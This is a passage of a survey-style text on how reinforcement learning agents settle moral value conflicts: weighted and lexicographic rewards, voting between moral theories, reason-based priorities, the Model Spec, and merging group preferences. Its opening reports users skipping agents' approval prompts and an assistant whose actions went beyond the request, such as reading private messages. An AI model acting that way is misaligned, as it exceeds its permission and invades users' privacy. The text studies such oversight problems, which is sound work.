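People who get too many questions may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work rather than growing trust.

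A careless click does more harm when the agent reuses it. Chaput's agent might repeat the choice for hundreds of hours, whereas in MORAL it would be one answer among 25. Very fast answers may be careless, but people also answer easy questions fast. Boerstler and colleagues used a better check, in which two of the 60 cases in each session included a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. They discarded the whole session if a participant chose that patient. A smart grid agent could occasionally include a clearly dominated action among the options, and stop storing answers for the day if the user picks it.

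### How the display steers the choice

The way an agent presents a question can also change the answer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared simulated behaviours either two at a time or in groups they could explore. With groups, they gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and their error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Most of the experts already knew the training method, so householders might not do as well.

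Yan's results suggest that people's answers also depend on what happens before the question. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these. People who had set their own rules approved 67% of those they were asked about, although the descriptions were identical. The rules had already decided some of these actions, but that doesn't explain the gap, because 60% still went ahead in this group when those are counted. Yan's data don't show why the groups differed, and part of the group that set rules joined later without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who write their own rules will then check more carefully.

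Chaput's dashed line, which marks the average, could itself influence people's choices. If three actions score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on equity, the last is above average. Adding a fourth that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.6, so the same action is now only average. The user's own acceptance threshold would be a steadier reference. Nobody seems to have tested how much the line matters. A designer could show people the same dilemma with and without it, shuffle the order of the actions each time, and see whether their choices change more often than when the display stays the same.

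## Turning priorities among values into behaviour

An agent doesn't need to consult a human if its designer has already decided how to settle every moral conflict. The designer can rank the moral values, hold a vote between moral theories, or teach the agent which reasons outweigh others. No one then has to be on call to answer the agent's questions, but people also don't see a conflict before the agent acts on it, so they can discover a wrong priority only from its behaviour.

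### Weights that guarantee a ranking

Suppose ethics must come before the agent's task, and the agent has two options. One scores 10 on the task and 0 on ethics, and the other scores 4 on the task and 1 on ethics. If the agent adds the scores, it takes the first option, because 10 is more than 5. If the designer multiplies the ethics score by a weight w, the second option is worth 4 + w, which is more than 10 only if w is above 6. With a weight of 7, the agent maximises a single number and still puts ethics first.

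Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend this idea to several moral values. They treat the agent's own task as a moral value called achievement, which may not come first in the ranking. They call a policy ethical if it does as well as possible on the top moral value, then as well as possible on the next one without giving up anything on the first, and so on down the list. This is known as a lexicographic ordering.

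An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), proves that suitable weights always exist if the numbers of situations and actions are finite. With two moral values and a weight of 1 on the less important one, the weight w on the more important one must satisfy:

w > (V₁(ρ) − V₁(π)) / (V₂(π) − V₂(ρ))

Here π is the ethical policy, and ρ is any policy that does worse on the more important moral value. V₁ is the long-run score on the less important moral value, and V₂ is the long-run score on the more important one. In the small example, the right side is (10 − 4) / (1 − 0) = 6. The weight must exceed the largest ratio across all choices of ρ and all starting situations. For three moral values, the proof first merges the two less important ones into one weighted score, then applies the same argument.

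Checking every policy would take far too long, so the procedure narrows them down:

1. It finds the policies that are best under at least one set of positive weights.
2. It sorts them by the ranking and takes the top one, which is the ethical policy.
3. It looks for weights that put the ethical policy ahead of all the others by a small margin, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1. If several sets of weights would do, it prefers the one that pays the agent the least reward in total.

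The policies that weighted sums miss don't matter here, because any policy that is best under a ranking of the values is also best under some set of weights.

The agent then learns from the weighted sum with ordinary Q-learning. The designer used the separate signals to build this single reward, but the agent never receives them, so it can't notice a conflict or report what it gave up. The designer can still show people the policies from step 1 before settling on a ranking.

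### What the guarantee covers

The result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns rewards that rank all policies correctly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues only require the right policy to rank first. The table illustrates the difference with four actions from the 2023 paper, listed from best to worst according to the ranking of moral values.

| Scores, most important moral value first | Total with weights 4, 3 and 1 | Total with equal weights |
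|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 3) | 47 | 15 |
| (8, 1, −2) | 33 | 7 |
| (2, 5, 3) | 26 | 10 |
| (−1, 5, 4) | 15 | 8 |

Both sets of weights rank the right action first. But equal weights rank the action that should be second last, so an agent that hasn't yet found the best action may learn to prefer the wrong alternative. A designer who expects training to stop early should therefore give the higher-priority moral values larger weights than the guarantee requires.

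In the driving example, a car crosses a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy patches, and its values are ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 on achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bump. Step 1 found 14 policies. The ethical policy scored 6 on achievement and avoided all safety and comfort penalties. The policy that maximised achievement alone scored 10, but lost 20 on one of the other two values and 7.5 on the other.

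Step 3 gave achievement a weight of 1, and comfort and safety weights of 0.75 and 0.55. The paper's notation assigns 0.75 to comfort, but parts of its text imply that it belongs to safety. A car trained with these weights learned the ethical policy. Achievement has the largest weight even though it is the least important moral value. This is possible because the weights only have to work on this road, where the car can reach its destination without hitting anything.

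Suppose roadworks leave only two routes of equal length, one over two bumps and one on which the car hits a pedestrian. The weighted penalty is at least 20 × 0.55 = 11 for the bumps and at most 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 for hitting the pedestrian. A car trained on the new road with the old weights would therefore learn to hit the pedestrian, even though safety ranks highest. The designer has to repeat the procedure whenever the environment changes, and should test the old weights on situations where every option breaks some rule.

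Repeating it can be slow. The workshop paper measured how long this takes in artificial grids with one dimension for each moral value and seven positions along each dimension.

| Moral values | Situations | Average time for step 1 | Average time for steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
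| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.013 seconds |

With more than seven moral values, almost all the grids took over ten hours. Each added value makes the grid seven times larger. From four values to seven, the total time grows about 3,000-fold but the time per situation only about ninefold, so most of the increase comes from the size of the grid. If people change only the ranking, the designer can reuse the results of step 1, get new weights almost instantly, and then retrain the agent.

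The procedure also requires a complete model of the environment. In the smart grid, each agent's environment changes as its neighbours learn, so the guarantee would not directly apply. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) presents an approximate method for several agents learning together, but with only one moral value.

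With a complete ranking of the moral values, the agent has no need to consult a person while it is running, unless two policies have identical scores on every moral value. The ranking settles even conflicts in which a tiny gain in one value comes with a large loss in another. For example, if equity ranks above well-being, the agent prefers scores of 0.71 for equity and 0.10 for well-being to scores of 0.70 and 0.90, and leaves its household cold for a gain of 0.01 in equity. If one moral value's score collapses while the scores of those above it barely improve, the ranking may be wrong or too strict. According to the 2026 paper, the car's behaviour depends on the order of the moral values, so a designer can train one agent for each plausible order and let people compare the results.

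### Moral theories without a common scale

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a credence, the designer's probability that it is correct. Unlike a moral value such as equity, a moral theory is a standard for judging the whole action. Under utilitarianism, for example, everyone an action harms counts, while under many deontological theories causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

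The simplest method is to multiply each theory's score by its credence and add the results. Suppose a trolley will hit five people unless the agent switches it to a track with one person on it, and both theories have a credence of 0.5.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum if deontological scores are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't switch | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
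| Switch | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5.5 |

The agent switches in the first case but not in the second. Yet multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change which actions or gambles it favours. Unlike cents and euros, the two scores may have no correct exchange rate, because the utilitarian score counts people harmed and the deontological score measures how far the agent caused the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that a common scale might exist but be hard to find, in which case experts' verdicts on particular cases could help reveal it.

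They propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence rather than the size of its numbers, and they test two ways to achieve this. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. The programs start each run with equal voting budgets. At every step, they cast votes of any size for or against each action, and these votes draw on their budgets. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Over repeated runs, each program learns to use its budget in the way that best serves its theory.

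Variance voting removes this room for tactics by calculating the votes directly from the Q-values:

total vote for action a = Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, and μᵢ(s) is the average of the theory's Q-values for the actions available in situation s. σᵢ measures how much those Q-values typically differ between actions, and comes from averaging their variance over all the situations the agent meets. If σᵢ came from the current situation alone, a choice between one death and two would count as much as a choice between one death and ten.

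In a simplified trolley problem where the number of people on the main track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, including fractions, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With five people on the track, switching raises the utilitarian score by 4, or 1.5 after dividing by σ, and lowers the deontological score by 1, or 2 after dividing. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence, it doesn't switch. Making the deontological scores ten times larger doesn't change the result, because their σ also becomes ten times larger. With eight people, the utilitarian gain after dividing is 2.7, so the agent switches.

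### How the votes went wrong

Ecoffet and Lehman tried both methods in small grid worlds based on trolley problems.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people on the main track | Made no difference in a single decision | Made switching more likely |
| A compromise between the theories is available | Never chosen, apart from minor errors | Chosen when credences were similar |
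| A new option that is worst under both theories | Made no difference | Made switching less likely |

In a single decision, a program in Nash voting gains nothing by saving any of its budget, so it spends everything on its favourite action, however little is at stake. The theory with the higher credence therefore always wins. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget for both, without knowing how many people would be on the track in the second, the programs learned to save some votes if little was at stake in the first.

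The same tactics rule out compromise. In the second test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing harms the fewest people, and doing nothing is best under deontology. Diverting the trolley is second best under both theories, but Nash voting did not choose it. It sometimes did when the programs had trained without information about which theory they would face, which supports the view that tactics were partly the cause.

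Variance voting failed the third test, in which the agent could also cause a disaster that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory favours the disaster, but including it as an option makes the utilitarian scores vary far more, so dividing by σ shrinks every other utilitarian vote. In the simplified problem with equal credences, adding the disaster raises the number of people needed from about 6 to about 32 before the agent switches.

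Removing dominated actions before the vote, as Chaput's agent does before it shows options to a user, would solve this case. But the problem would return if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured the disaster, because the disaster would no longer be dominated. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect there is no complete solution. They cite Arrow's theorem, which implies that a non-random voting rule cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything.

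Random voting, in which the agent follows a theory drawn at random at each step with probability equal to its credence, can also be dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured a disaster, the agent would have a 63% chance of causing it within 1,000 decisions.

The way a designer divides up the theories can also change which action wins. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and deontology 40%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Utilitarianism can then cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20% each, and both recommend the same action as before, they can together cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying the votes by the credences afterwards.

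Ordinary Q-learning can also lead an agent to act in a way that no theory supports. In one grid world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Lying without pushing is pointless under both theories, but the agent often did it because the utilitarian Q-value for lying included the benefit of the push, even though the vote then went against pushing. Basing every theory's estimate on the action that the agent will actually take next avoids this mistake. Chaput's learning phase uses the same next action for every moral value, which prevents it within an exploration profile.

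These experiments show what kinds of failure to expect but not how often they occur. Each result comes from a single training run in a tiny world with hand-written scores. Nash voting often failed to settle, and Ecoffet and Lehman used their own judgement to choose which stage of training to show for the unstable runs.

Both methods always produce an action, so neither consults anyone. Variance voting keeps separate Q-values for each theory, and a designer could have the agent ask a person when the theories favour different actions. The votes can't show that every action is unacceptable, though, because they only compare the available actions with each other. The agent would need something like Chaput's acceptance thresholds to detect that.

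A wrong credence is easiest to see at the point where behaviour changes. If the credence in deontology is too high, the agent switches the trolley only when a larger group is at risk. People can more easily judge whether it should switch to save three people or eight than whether a credence of 0.4 is right. Ecoffet and Lehman's networks take the credences as an input, so a designer can adjust them without retraining. The designer should also check that adding an option nobody wants does not move the switching point.

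### Reasons that outweigh other reasons

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a thesis by Lisa Dargasz, avoids assigning relative weights to moral considerations. Its example is a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. If the robot bumps into people on the bridge, they may fall into the river, and people in the river drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can learn rules that link a fact to an obligation. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them.

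The design builds on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, and works as follows:

1. The robot lists the morally relevant facts that hold at the moment.
2. It finds the obligations that follow from them and checks whether one action can satisfy them all.
3. If the obligations conflict, it follows the reason with the higher priority. If it hasn't learned a priority, it picks one of the reasons at random.
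4. If it now has a goal, such as a rescue, a policy trained for that goal takes control. If it has only prohibitions, a filter blocks the actions likely to violate them, and the robot continues its delivery.
5. If a judge disagrees with what the robot did, the judge names the obligation it should have followed and the fact behind it. The robot adds this rule if it is new, and ranks it above all the reasons it had just acted on.

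Suppose someone is in the water, but the robot would have to push a person off the bridge to get there in time. The robot has no priority yet between rescuing and not pushing. It picks the rule against pushing and moves away. The judge replies that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was in the water. From then on, the robot puts rescuing first whenever the two obligations conflict.

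The robot still learns how to carry out a rescue from rewards, such as 1 for each success, but nobody has to assign a number to how bad a push is compared with a drowning. The robot can also report which facts and which priority led to its action, so the judge has something specific to correct.

One correction applies to many situations, which is also the main risk. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on how likely a push is, how much harm it would do and whether the robot could still reach the drowning person in time. The rule above includes none of these factors. If the judge was thinking of a case where a collision was unlikely, the robot will apply the same priority when a collision is certain. A designer can add more specific facts, such as "a collision is likely", but then the robot needs corrections for more combinations of facts.

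Inconsistent judges cause a more serious problem, because the algorithm adds priorities but never removes them. If the judge first puts rescuing above not pushing and later says the opposite, each reason outranks the other. Under the thesis's definitions, both reasons are then defeated, so the robot has no obligation in that conflict and carries on with the delivery. Boerstler and colleagues found that people contradict themselves in hard cases, so the robot should report a contradictory correction to the judge instead of storing it.

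The robot can also register conflicts that aren't real. The rescue policy recommends exactly one action in each situation. If that action is unsafe for the person on the bridge, the robot registers a conflict, even if it could satisfy both obligations by waiting a moment or taking another route.

This design has a more natural place for a question to the user than the others in this section. When two reasons conflict and the robot has no priority between them, it can identify exactly which priority is missing. Dargasz has the robot choose at random and learn from the judge afterwards. That is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real bridge a random choice could let somebody drown. A designer could have the robot ask the user instead whenever there is time to wait for an answer. The user would then choose between two stated reasons rather than compare sixteen scores, as Chaput's interface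 requires.

An agent with a wrong priority makes the same mistake consistently. The robot might push people off the bridge every time it sees someone in the water, however many people are on the bridge. This is easier to recognise than the occasional odd choice of an agent with slightly wrong weights, but the harm recurs until somebody corrects the priority.

Dargasz built a prototype and compared it with an agent trained on multi-objective rewards. Dargasz describes the results as promising, but they also exposed limitations of the design. A rule-based program acted as the judge, so the experiments don't show how the robot would handle human corrections. For broader comparisons, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark that tests whether agents respect a hierarchy of moral requirements over a series of decisions.

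### Whether rewards can represent moral reasons

The thesis also objects to moral rewards in principle, arguing that assigning numbers to outcomes commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. But a reward can depend on the action as well as the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores give −4 for pushing the large man and 0 for doing nothing, even if ten people die as a result. The objection still partly holds, because a reward turns a prohibition into a quantity that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Weights that guarantee a ranking prevent this, but only in the environment for which the designer computed them.

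*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, by Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik, approaches the question from the philosophy of what makes anything right, good or a reason for action. Knoks and Slavkovik claim that some systems lack a moral reward function, not that such functions are impossible. One such system learns from demonstrations of the desired behaviour that the game character Pac-Man shouldn't eat ghosts. It also infers rewards for eating dots, which is merely good play. Since the inferred rewards mix morality with success in the game, they don't count them as a moral reward function.

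Knoks and Slavkovik also find a single moral reward too crude, because promises and harms are different kinds of reason and a single number can represent only one kind. Separate rewards partly solve this, since each can represent a different way in which an action is good. They therefore think the system of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fits moral philosophy much better than the Pac-Man system does, but they have two objections to it.

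They doubt that achievement is a moral value, since it represents the agent's own objective. If achievement ranks above comfort, the car will drive over bumps to arrive sooner, which they regard as putting self-interest ahead of morality. A designer can easily avoid this by always ranking achievement last.

They also object that the ranking is the same in every situation. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way. The child's welfare matters more than the promise. But if you have promised to bring your friend medicine they urgently need, and the child has only dropped a toy in the pond, the promise matters more. A ranking that always puts welfare above promises gets the second case wrong.

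This is a strong objection to strict rankings but a weaker one to rewards in general, because a weighted sum depends on the amounts as well as the weights. Suppose saving the child scores 100 on welfare and retrieving the toy scores 1, while keeping the dinner promise scores 5 and keeping the medicine promise scores 50. Equal weights then give the right answer in both cases. The designer still has to justify those numbers, and so faces the problem of incomparable scales again. But unless someone supplies facts that distinguish a drowning child from a lost toy, the reason-based robot also applies one fixed priority to both cases.

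Rewards can also be ranked differently in different situations. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) gives each context its own order of objectives and its own rewards, where a context is any set of situations that call for the same order. The algorithm computes a policy for each context and combines them into one. It also removes cycles, in which a robot crosses into a new context whose policy sends it back. In simulation and on a mobile robot, the method balanced objectives across several contexts. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* suggests another way to soften a ranking, by considering only policies that reach a minimum score on every moral value.

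A ranking that depends on context can still go wrong if the robot misjudges the context. If it treats the lost toy as an emergency, it will break the promise about the medicine even though both rankings are sensible. A designer can look for this by changing one detail at a time and checking when the behaviour changes. When the robot can't tell which context it is in, it has a good reason to ask a person. The method assumes that the contexts and their rankings are known in advance or can be inferred from experts' data, and the paper acknowledges that drawing them up is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

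## Who should set the priorities

Somebody has to supply the rankings, credences and weights an agent uses, and the answers it stores after asking a question. In the smart grid, that could be the system's designer, each resident or the neighbourhood as a whole.

Setting priorities means deciding which moral values give way when they conflict. Someone must also decide which values to include and what counts as respecting each one. Different people can make these three decisions. For example, a neighbourhood could list the values, engineers could work out when a purchase from the national grid harms the environment, and each resident could set their own priorities.

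*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, also separates these tasks. It describes earlier work on identifying a society's values, estimating each member's priorities and merging those priorities. It notes that learning what each value means in practice is a further problem.

Whoever defines a moral value can get the outcome they want without changing anyone's priorities. For example, if a designer defines equity as equal energy for every building, a household of six gets no more than a household of one. Giving equity more weight only makes the agent enforce this more strictly.

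### Designers and developers

The best argument for letting designers set the priorities is that they can settle them before anyone uses the system. The agent then applies the same rules to everyone, and an auditor can test those rules in advance. The main drawback is that a few people make moral choices for everyone the system affects.

A current example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its language models to behave. It is a written document, not a reward with several components. In October 2026, as the company announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them in this order:

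1. Be faithful to human intent.
2. Minimise harm.
3. Be honest and transparent.
4. Facilitate human agency.
5. Act with care.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but this is not a strict ranking like the self-driving car's order of safety, comfort and achievement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers and users can direct the model only within boundaries OpenAI sets, so a user's intent does not override a firm safety limit.

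When instructions conflict, the model follows a chain of command that ranks the sources of instructions rather than the values. Root-level instructions rank highest and can come only from the Model Spec. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and the model may depart from guidelines even without an explicit instruction. In the October update, OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, which gave users more say over a principle that can protect other people. Mowshowitz regrets this, but when Mowshowitz consulted an AI model, its assessment was that the change made no practical difference.

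This example supports the argument about auditing, because Mowshowitz could find the change by comparing two published versions. But published values don't settle every conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An auditor would have to test the model's behaviour to learn how it trades honesty against care in those cases.

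OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can help shape, but it still writes the Model Spec and trains the models, so the decisions remain concentrated in one company. The Model Spec warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants. A similar worry applies to a designer who decides this for millions of people, although a public document at least lets them object.

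### Individual users

Chaput would leave the priorities to each user. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* assumes that ethics comes from humans and that people rank moral values differently. Users also know things about their situation that the agent can't observe. Each user therefore sets their own acceptance thresholds and settles their own dilemmas, and agents in the same neighbourhood can behave differently.

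This works well when residents weigh their own comfort against their own electricity bill, because they bear most of the consequences. Even then, their choices may not reflect what they want. Deschamps and colleagues cite economic research on the gap between people's revealed and actual preferences.

The main difficulty is with equity, because one resident's priorities affect the neighbours. Suppose three households each need 600 watt-hours, but the local plant has only 1,200. If they share equally, each gets 400, or 67% of its need. If one household takes its full 600, the other two get 300 each, or 50%. The resident of the first household sees a low equity score and may accept it, but the neighbours have no say. If the resident applies that choice to every evening, the neighbours lose energy each time.

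Acceptance thresholds do not protect the neighbours either, because the user can set the threshold for equity to zero. Chaput advises against this, since the agent then ignores equity when it checks whether an action is acceptable. But with either-or thresholds, one of the user's lists may leave out equity, so a user might accept any action that provides enough comfort at a low enough price.

Chaput's trial had only one human user, so it doesn't show what happens when residents' choices conflict. A designer could test this by simulating five residents with different priorities and measuring how each one's answers affect the others' comfort. If other residents bear most of the loss, the one who answered should not decide alone.

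A neighbourhood could limit the problem by agreeing on a minimum threshold for equity. Residents could set a higher threshold for their own building but not a lower one. The agent would also have to enforce the minimum when it shows options in a dilemma, or a resident could still pick an action below it.

### Learning the priorities of groups

If a choice affects a whole neighbourhood, it makes sense for the neighbourhood to set the priorities, but first someone has to find out what they are. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues developed a method for this, SVSL-P, which assumes that people nearly agree on what each moral value means but may weigh the values differently. It learns one set of these meanings, called groundings, for everybody and a separate value system for each cluster of people with similar priorities.

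SVSL-P learns from comparisons between two runs of behaviour. Each person says which run is better on each moral value separately, and which is better overall. The method then works as follows:

1. It fits the groundings and an initial set of clusters to existing comparisons.
2. The agent acts in its environment, each time using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster.
3. At regular intervals, a random group of people compares some of the agent's recent runs.
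4. The method moves each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall answers.
5. It updates the groundings and the weights, recalculates the rewards for past experience, and continues training the policy.

One neural network takes the weights as an input and produces a policy for each cluster. To choose the clusters, the method minimises

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

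Representativeness is the average share of a person's overall comparisons that their cluster's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. More clusters can fit people better, but the formula discourages clusters that judge almost identically.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two environments. The first is a burning building with 400 situations, where firefighters can follow professional practice or put saving lives above everything else. It has 15 people with five value systems. The second is the driving grid with safety, comfort and achievement, and has 28 people with 14 value systems. Each person gave 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each moral value, and the researchers kept half of these for testing.

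The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods that learn from comparisons. SVSL, its predecessor, uses only the existing comparisons and collects no new ones about the agent's own runs. PbMORL does collect them but does not identify clusters, so the researchers assigned people to sets of weights afterwards. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column shows the largest shortfall of the clusters' policies relative to a reference set of good policies, so lower is better.

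| Environment | Method | Overall comparisons predicted | Comparisons on single moral values predicted | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 91.5% | 85.9% | 46.65 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.2% | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.17 |
| Driving | SVSL | 77.1% | 69.5% | 18.56 |
| Driving | PbMORL | 89.0% | 76.1% | 1.78 |
| Driving | SVSL-P | 90.8% | 83.9% | 1.52 |

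SVSL-P did best on every measure in the table, but in the driving grid its advantage on the last measure is small compared with the variation between runs. It also requires less from people than PbMORL, which may need them to make comparisons under any set of weights, not just their own.

With the firefighters, SVSL predicted over 90% of overall comparisons, yet its policies were incompetent. The learned rewards did not generalise to the situations the agent met when it acted. Designers should therefore test the behaviour that learned priorities produce, as well as their predictions.

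The clusters were also imperfect. SVSL-P found four clusters in eight of the ten firefighter runs and five in the other two. In the driving grid it found four to six, although there were 14 value systems. Sometimes two clusters with different preferences led to the same policy. In the firefighter runs, only 47% of the clusters' weights produced a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, though the other policies came close. The figure for PbMORL was 41%.

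A high average can also hide poor predictions for a few people. Suppose the method predicts 95% of the answers of 26 people in the driving grid but only 36% of the answers of the other two. The average would still be the 90.8% in the table. A designer should look at the person each cluster represents worst.

The tests used only simulated people, who all shared the same groundings, so the results can't show how the method would handle residents who disagree about what equity means. If one resident thinks it means equal energy and another thinks it means equal comfort, the method would have to treat one of them as mistaken.

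The method also does not specify which cluster the agent should serve when its action affects everyone. A self-driving car with one passenger can use that passenger's cluster. In the smart grid, each building's agent could use its resident's cluster, but this brings back the problem of the neighbours. Dividing the local plant's electricity requires one policy for everybody.

### Merging different priorities

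The simplest way to get one policy is to average the groups' weights. Suppose group A gives equity a weight of 0.6 and environmental sustainability 0.4, and group B gives well-being 0.6 and sustainability 0.4. Each of three options scores 1 on a different moral value and 0 on the other two.

| Option | Group A's total | Group B's total | Total with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equity | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
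| Best for well-being | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Best for sustainability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent picks the sustainable option, even though neither group puts sustainability first or would choose that option.

The sustainable option can still be a reasonable choice, because each group prefers it to the other group's favourite. With shared groundings and weighted sums, an option's total under the average weights is the average of the groups' totals, so the agent never picks an option that both groups like less than some other option. But averaging the weights ignores any minimum a group has. If each group's minimum is 0.5, neither group accepts the sustainable option, while each of the other two options is acceptable to one group.

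The result also depends on whether the designer averages over households or clusters. If group A has 25 households and group B has five, averaging over households gives weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the equity option wins. If a clustering method happens to split group A into two identical clusters, averaging over clusters makes equity and sustainability tie. Since SVSL-P found different numbers of clusters in different runs, a designer should not weight every cluster equally.

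Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues cite another approach, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* by Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024), which treats merging as a regression problem. For a single weight, the idea is to choose the number w that makes this sum as small as possible:

|w − w₁|ᵖ + … + |w − wₙ|ᵖ

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights that n people give to a moral value, and p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose five households give equity weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The merged weight is the median, 0.2, when p = 1 and the mean, 0.36, when p = 2. As p grows, it approaches 0.55, halfway between the extremes, which keeps the largest disagreement as small as possible. Lera-Leri and colleagues present this as a range from utilitarian to egalitarian merging.

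A high p protects people with unusual priorities, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the last household claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.2, the mean rises to 0.38 and the midpoint rises to 0.6.

Similar weights can still lead to very different behaviour, because choosing by weighted sum sometimes jumps from one extreme to another. A designer can avoid this by combining people's satisfaction with each option instead of their weights. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues discuss two rules for doing so. The generalised Gini rule sorts people from least to most satisfied and gives the least satisfied the most weight. The Nash rule multiplies the satisfaction of all n people and takes the nth root. In this example, the Gini rule gives a weight of 0.8 to the less satisfied group and 0.2 to the other.

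| Option | Satisfaction of the two groups | Average | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Q | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| R | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The average selects P, the Nash rule selects Q and the Gini rule selects R, so choosing a rule is a moral choice. One advantage of the Nash rule is that its result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's scores. If the second group's scores were twice as large, the average and the Gini rule would both switch to Q, while the Nash rule would still select Q. However, the Nash rule gives zero to any option that leaves one group with zero satisfaction, so a single group can rule out an option.

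These rules can also work in two steps. Each person first weighs the moral values, and the rule then merges the results. In 2024, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning agent that did both steps. SVSL-P supplies the groundings and each cluster's weights for such an agent, but not the merging rule.

### Voting and the case for social choice

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to handle disagreement in the feedback they train models on. This is reasonable because a developer who pools everyone's comparisons already merges their preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. Using social choice theory makes the rule explicit, so people can examine and dispute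 it.

Voting over policies has a practical advantage too. People only need to rank a few ways of running the neighbourhood, so nobody has to put their satisfaction on a common scale. But majority votes can go in circles. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies as follows:

- Group 1: X, then Y, then Z
- Group 2: Y, then Z, then X
- Group 3: Z, then X, then Y

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the neighbourhood votes on X and Y first and then on the winner and Z, it chooses Z. If it starts with Y and Z and then votes on the winner and X, it chooses X.

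Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also warn that voting takes time. But a utility function that designers write in advance for everybody may represent only average preferences and neglect minority views. In a smart grid, where hourly votes would be unworkable, residents could vote once a season on a small set of policies, with the merging rule and the order of votes fixed beforehand.

### Limits on every owner

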